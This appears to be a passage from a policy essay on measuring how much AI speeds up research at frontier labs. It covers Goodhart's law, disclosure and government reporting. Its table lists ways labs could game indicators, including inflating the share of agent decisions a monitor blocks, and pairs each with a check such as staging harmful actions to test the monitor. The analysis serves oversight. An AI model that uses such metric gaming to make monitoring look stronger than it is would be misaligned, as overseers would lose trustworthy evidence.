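Once duties depend on a number, people have a reason to influence the number directly. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Suppose a rule takes effect when AI leads half of a lab's research, and one lab is at 55%. For a tenth of that AI-led work, the lab could have an engineer choose between two of the agent's plans halfway through. A grader might then rate those tasks AL3 instead of AL4, and the share would fall to 49.5%, even if the engineer always accepted the plan the agent recommended.

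The table gives one such method for each of the main indicators, with a possible check.

| Indicator | How to move it without changing the facts | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Drop a benchmark on which the newest model did unusually well | Fix the list of benchmarks in advance |
| Prediction loss | Test the model on text that is harder to predict | Let an outsider choose the text |
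| Share of research led by AI | Add a token human decision to each task | Have outsiders rate a sample of the work |
| Staff survey | Ask about value instead of speed, which tends to lower the answers | Keep the question and the group of respondents the same |
| Controlled experiment | Select tasks that AI helps with least | Draw tasks at random from real work |
| Safety compute share | Classify mixed projects as safety work | Compare the classifications with job logs |
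| Share of agent decisions blocked | Count one action as ten smaller decisions | Stage harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches |
| Number of incident reports | Combine several incidents in one report | Require a count of events in each report |
| Outside assessment | Remove mainly the evidence that points one way | Let the evaluator state which way the removed evidence points |

A lab can get the answer it wants without falsifying anything, by choosing its method after seeing the results. For example, METR's alternative analyses of the same AECI scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so a lab could report a factor above or below 2 and still have a defensible method. Choosing the method before training the next model would prevent this, as long as the lab also had to publish the result.

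Labs may want the same figure to look high to one audience and low to another. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. If that is right, rapid automation is good news for investors but brings extra burdens under the safety policy. A company with both audiences can't easily give each a different figure, which offers some protection against distortion. A private lab with no investors to impress would have less reason to report high automation.

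### Evaluators inside the lab

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would be best placed to notice changes in measurement methods and ask about the reasons, because they would be permanent and have employee-like access. METR saw Anthropic's records for eleven weeks. McCandlish stresses that METR's project was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before Anthropic committed to them, but he considers it a good illustration of their value.

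Some of Anthropic's recent promises would be very hard to check without embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of his essay on pacing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. These measures go somewhat further than the October prospectus, in which Mowshowitz found a commitment to embedded evaluators but no willingness to slow down without the rest of the industry.

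Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic's prospectus gives some independent reason to believe in the delay, since it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. An evaluator could check the 14-day rule by using logs to compare the date a model finished training with the date of the first capability experiment that used it. Logs would be less helpful if a researcher got an idea from the new model during exempt safety work and then applied it elsewhere.

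The length of the wait matters because new models arrive often. Anthropic finished training its last three known internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait keeps each new model out of capability research for about a third of its time as the newest. Amodei also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab. If that wait worked the same way and models kept arriving at the same rate, capability researchers would always be using a model one or two generations behind the newest.

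Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to publish what it finds, as METR learned at Anthropic. Future agreements could at least give evaluators the right to announce immediately that they believe a lab has crossed one of its own thresholds.

### Reports to governments

A government can receive evidence that a lab won't publish. Chan and colleagues consider four of their metrics promising for confidential reports: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of R&D spending. They suggest the reported figures could be combined into industry-wide totals.

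Combined figures for all labs protect commercial secrets, unless there are only two labs, in which case each could work out the other's figure from its own. But combined figures can hide a lab that is speeding up much more than the others. If three labs are improving 1.1 times as fast as before and a fourth 2.5 times as fast, the average is 1.45, even though one lab has passed 2. Combined figures are therefore better for informing the public about trends than for enforcing a threshold, which would require the government to have each lab's figure.

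Existing law requires some reporting, but little of it concerns pace. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased ones. But the law does not specifically require labs to report how fast their models are improving, how much research AI does, or how they divide their compute. A lab can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

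Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes rules that would start at 10^25 operations and cover developers that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. The spending test matters for automated research because a lab that kept its best models for its own use might have little revenue.

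### The "if-then" proposal

Under a plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a lab that crossed a threshold for dangerous automated research would have incentives to move its resources elsewhere. IFP expects that even paced automated research might improve capabilities much faster than now, and it doesn't intend the plan to hold progress at today's rate.

Conditional rules may be easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown. People who think automation will never double the pace of progress lose little by accepting a rule that applies only after a doubling, and the rule gives a safeguard to those who expect one soon. IFP makes a similar argument for concrete thresholds. It also wants near-term policies that are worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, and that don't put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

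The condition that triggers action is the difficult part of such an agreement. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, higher trend with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A threshold would therefore have led to action only if it had been set on Anthropic's benchmarks. The agreement would have to specify the index, the baseline, and who calculates the result. Otherwise, parties who disagree about whether AI is accelerating would also disagree about whether the rule applies.

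Self-reporting also conflicts with IFP's aim of protecting cautious companies, because a lab that measures its pace carefully will trigger the rule before competitors that barely measure theirs. IFP's other recommendations address part of this problem. IFP wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, require labs to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated R&D, and protect whistleblowers. It also proposes a public-private consortium to develop technology for verifying how labs use their chips, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

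### How much to disclose

McCandlish's two objections to publishing details, commercial secrecy and the risk of speeding up competitors, also apply partly to summary figures. If other labs learn that agents doubled Anthropic's pace, they may hand more of their own research to agents without waiting for better monitoring. A lab that publishes its failures can also draw criticism that a silent competitor avoids.

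One argument for publishing such data is that Anthropic has admitted missing an acceleration until after it happened, and outside analysts with the same data might have noticed it sooner. Coordination also requires figures from more than one lab. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable measurements regularly. Those developers have less reason to do so if Anthropic keeps its most informative measurements private. And if automation does turn out to be dangerous, governments will have little evidence beyond the companies' word when they have to decide on restrictions that affect everyone.

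Labs could publish some of the sensitive material after a delay. A training method that gives a lab a large advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and releasing the details then would let researchers check old conclusions with little harm to the lab. A delay works less well for figures on the overall pace of progress. A lab moving at twice its old rate would make what used to be two years of progress before a figure withheld for twelve months became public.
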